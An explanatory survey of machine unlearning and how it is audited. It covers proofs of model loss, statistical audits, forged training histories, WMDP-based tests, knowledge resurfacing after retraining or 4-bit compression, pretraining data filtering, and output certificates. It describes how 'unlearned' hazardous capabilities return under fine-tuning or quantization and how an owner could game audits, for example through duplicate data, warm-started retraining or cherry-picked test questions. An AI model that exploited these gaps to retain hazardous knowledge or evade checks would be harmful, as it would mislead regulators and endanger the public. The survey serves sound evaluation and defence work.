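It takes a long time to prove every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of only 600 steps would take about six days to prove. They avoid this by leaving training out of the proof. The owner commits to a language model's weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the owner can't tune the model to pass. The owner then proves what loss the model has on that text.

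Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof on 512 tokens (word pieces) of text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They got these estimates by adding up benchmark times for separate operations. The method proves how a model behaves, not how its owner trained it, although its name stands for a proof of training. An auditor could use it to confirm that a deleted document has a high loss under the committed weights. But this is the same kind of evidence that a membership inference attack provides, and it can't show that the document's influence is gone.

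Whether an unlearning algorithm works is a separate question from whether an owner ran it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) develops a statistical test for the algorithm itself. In each run, the auditor randomly chooses some batches of data, trains a model on data that includes them, and then unlearns them. A program then uses the result to guess which batches the model was trained on. If it beats chance by a large enough margin, the auditor can calculate a lower bound on the algorithm's privacy parameter.

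They tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Shakespeare's text. Algorithms with mathematical guarantees had very low bounds, consistent with their claims. Methods without guarantees, such as further training on the remaining data, often had bounds above 50 or 60. A parameter of 50 allows some outcomes to be e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely as under the reference procedure, which is practically no protection. A high bound can refute a claim of unlearning, but a low one may only mean that the guessing program was weak. The auditor must also be able to run the algorithm many times, and the result doesn't show what an owner did with a particular model.

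### Data outside the proof

All the proofs of unlearning start from the data the owner committed to. If the owner commits to two copies of a photograph under different names, a valid proof can cover the removal of one while the other stays in training. In Wang and colleagues' design, the people who supply data check and sign the commitments that mark their deletions. That helps when the owner collects data from known contributors, but people whose data was scraped from the web may not know there is anything to sign.

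Suliman and colleagues point out that a training record is evidence about a model's data only if training began from random weights. An owner who starts "retraining" from the old model, or from another model trained on an undeclared copy of the deleted data, could correctly prove every later step and still keep that data's influence. For neural networks, an audit therefore has to cover where the starting weights came from as well as the data. A proof about the new model also doesn't show that the owner has stopped using the old one.

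## What the result means for removing hazardous knowledge

Thudi and colleagues wrote about removing identified training examples and experimented on a small image classifier. They did not discuss hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge in a model that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Later readers made that connection, which holds only in part. Someone worried about hazardous knowledge may be asking about the model's history (did the owner train it on these documents?) or its capability (can it help someone cause harm?).

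Forging concerns a model's training history. Suppose two companies release language models with identical weights, but only one company trained its model on a certain collection of virology papers. A regulator can't tell from the weights which company did. But the two models will respond alike in the same setting, so they are equally dangerous. And if training without the papers can lead to the same weights, leaving them out doesn't guarantee a safer model.

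Capability is hard to judge for a different reason. Testers can show that a model has hazardous knowledge by getting it to produce some. If they fail, the knowledge may be absent, or they may not have found the right way to ask.

### Why leaving out documents may not remove a capability

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing the influence of training data and suppressing unwanted outputs. A model's owner can remove a document's influence by retraining without it, but most methods that researchers call unlearning in language models only make certain outputs less likely, and can leave the information in the weights. Even after retraining, a model may still be able to produce much the same output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures. It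 can still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

A language model can likewise work out hazardous facts from harmless ones. High-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules, and few people would want a model without it. A developer can more easily justify excluding something as specific as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus.

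Users can also supply knowledge the model lacks. Someone who already has a recipe from another source might only need the model to explain a step they don't understand. Bogen and colleagues point out that whether a person can make a dangerous substance depends partly on what that person knows, which no change to the model controls.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. A capability draws on many pieces of knowledge from different fields, and a model may be able to rebuild the capability from what remains after unlearning, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. Much of this knowledge also has protective uses. A model that knows nothing about security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise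 them in new code.

Any definition that compares unlearning with retraining, including one based on procedures, starts from a list of examples to leave out. This makes such definitions difficult to apply to hazardous knowledge. Someone can at least try to list a person's photographs, but nobody knows where the list should end for the ability to help with a biological weapon.

### Testing models after unlearning

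*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a public way to measure hazardous knowledge. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Experts wrote questions close to dangerous topics and left out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

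The same paper introduced an unlearning method that changes a model's internal activations on hazardous text and tries to preserve them on ordinary text. On the language model Zephyr-7B, the method reduced the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model did much worse on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the method had not merely hidden the information.

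Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a harder test based on this definition: a method has removed a fact if, apart from the randomness of training, the resulting weights would have been the same had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training text had given that date, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to the difference. Because this definition compares what a procedure would produce in two possible worlds, inspecting a single model can't show whether a method meets it. The same is true of the stricter definitions that Thudi et al. discuss.

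Testers can look for facts that a method has hidden. Deeb and Roger split a set of unrelated facts into five groups and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning the date of one event shouldn't teach a model the date of another, so a high score on the fifth group means the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

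They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 157 questions per group. Some questions asked for the dates of twentieth-century events, and others came from a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. They tried three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

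That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, 88% of that would be about 62%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have kept about 37 of the original's 45 points above chance, which is still roughly four-fifths of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also ran the test on a version of Zephyr-7B that Li's group had put through a related unlearning method, and that model recovered most of its lost accuracy too.

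The results were different for made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of text. For these, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. Developers who test unlearning only on recently taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove removal, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test can't cover a broad skill such as programming, because it needs facts that are independent of one another.

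Other researchers, including Łucki and colleagues, have reached similar conclusions. Barez and colleagues cite that team's 2024 adversarial evaluation as evidence that supposedly unlearned abilities can resurface.

### When compression undoes unlearning

Developers often compress a language model before release by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits to store. Rounding can cancel a small edit. If the levels were 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning had moved from 0.52 to 0.51 would round to 0.5, just as it would have without unlearning.

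*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that existing methods fail under this kind of compression. In their account, methods that make a model forget lose the effect when the weights are rounded, while methods that survive rounding either barely change the model or damage it generally. Their proposed method, MANSU, makes larger changes to a small part of the network. Their scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology questions follow.

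| Method | Biology score before compression | Biology score after compression | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.3% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

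Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the hazardous text. When applied to all layers, it reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing, and compression then restored five points of the biology score. SimNPO's result held after compression, but the model had also lost most of its general knowledge.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than the headline. NPO, an existing method that trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely, did almost as well as MANSU and kept its effect after compression. No score returned to about 76%, as all of them would have if rounding had cancelled every edit. Results on another model, Qwen-3-8B, were also mixed, although SimNPO's cybersecurity score there rose by 13 points. Testers should examine the compressed version if that is what people will use.

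Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), one of the latest papers to test its method with WMDP, still uses Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. The results may not carry over to much larger models, which can probably infer more from the knowledge that remains.

### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge by leaving it out of the training data from the start, which amounts to exact unlearning in advance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens.

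Their filter first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter version discarded every match, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the last stage of training, a more selective version used a second program to identify which matches were about biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

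The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored at about chance on biology questions they had to answer without a list of options. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise their biology scores, though it quickly undid the safeguards added to other models after training.

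O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but think that good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. They built the filter's list of terms from the same collection of papers that underlies the WMDP biology questions, so the filter was well matched to the test and might miss hazardous material that uses other vocabulary. But they also used those papers for fine-tuning, which made it a demanding test of whether the models could relearn the answers.

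Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on abstracts of scientific papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on the target topic, largely prevented this. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model that can search the web may find such text, so the owner also has to control what the model can look up.

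### What a regulator could learn

A regulator would learn from an audit of the filtering what rule the developer used and which documents it excluded. An auditor could feasibly check the filter by repeating all or part of the run, which took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 GPUs in full. Confirming that the developer then trained the model only on the filtered text is much harder, because cryptographic proofs of training are still too slow for large language models.

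Even a perfect audit would leave the regulator uncertain about what the model can do. The developer may have followed the documented rule exactly but missed important papers, or the model may have inferred the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities that the audit misses. If a model gives an expert tester accurate help with a dangerous task, it has that capability, whatever documents the developer left out of the training data. The regulator would then know that the filter was too narrow or that filtering was not enough. But tests can't show that a company obeyed an order to stop using someone's data, because a model may reveal nothing about a person even though the company trained it on their medical records.

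An audit also makes it easier to interpret a test that fails to elicit hazardous knowledge. If a model refuses every hazardous question, testers can't easily tell whether the knowledge is absent or still in the model. Evidence that the relevant documents were never in the training data makes it more likely that the knowledge is absent. Retraining tests like Deeb and Roger's can add to that evidence and are particularly useful for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can fine-tune them and remove any output filters.

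Bogen and colleagues recommend that policymakers judge unlearning by whether a developer made reasonable efforts for a specific purpose, and not expect perfect results. For hazardous knowledge, those efforts would have to include controls on the whole system as well as on the training data.

### Certifying outputs instead

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that researchers should aim for statistical guarantees about a model's outputs instead of similarity to a retrained model. One of their reasons is that a retrained model can still do what unlearning was meant to prevent. In a test on ImageNet photographs, retraining without the data to be forgotten cut accuracy on those data from 84% to 33%. But when the model listed every label it scored as plausible, the list included the correct one almost as often as before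 retraining.

Under their definition, the owner chooses a rule for what counts as a successful answer and sets two limits, α and β:

P(success on material to keep) ≥ 1 − α

P(failure on material to forget) ≥ β

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, a model would have to answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and fail on at least 90% of the hazardous ones. The owner could use any method to achieve this, and the weights wouldn't have to resemble those of a retrained model.

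The definition suits tests of knowledge, where success means a correct answer. It works less well when answers are graded for toxic or otherwise harmful content, another use that Alkhatib and colleagues suggest. If success means a harmless answer, the second condition would require the model to give harmful ones.

Alkhatib and colleagues also cite the forging theorem as a reason to give up on similarity to retraining as the standard for unlearning, saying that an owner could fabricate a complete training history. The theorem doesn't show that any particular owner could do this. Forging also doesn't make retraining pointless, since an honest owner who retrains lacks only a way to prove it. Thudi and colleagues responded to that problem by asking for evidence about the procedure, while Alkhatib and colleagues change what the owner has to prove.

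The change makes sense for capability, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers should examine its answers. It doesn't help with history, and Alkhatib and colleagues concede that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy data protection law, which governs how companies use personal data. They suggest separate work on the weights to address this.

Even for capability, a guarantee about average behaviour offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, 500 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. About 300 random tests without a dangerous answer are enough to support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, but a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million. Attackers also don't choose their questions at random. Alkhatib and colleagues accept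 that their guarantees can fail when people deliberately probe for the forgotten material, and point to statistical methods that allow for differences between test questions and real use. Those methods still need an assumption about how large those differences can be, and fine-tuning produces a new model that the original tests didn't cover.

A statistical guarantee about a model's outputs also depends on how the test is run. It holds only if the test questions are a fair sample and the tested model is the one people will use. An owner who could try thousands of questions and submit only those with safe answers could get a certificate for a dangerous model. An auditor would therefore need to control how the questions are chosen, just as a verifier of retraining needs to control how the owner picks the minibatches.
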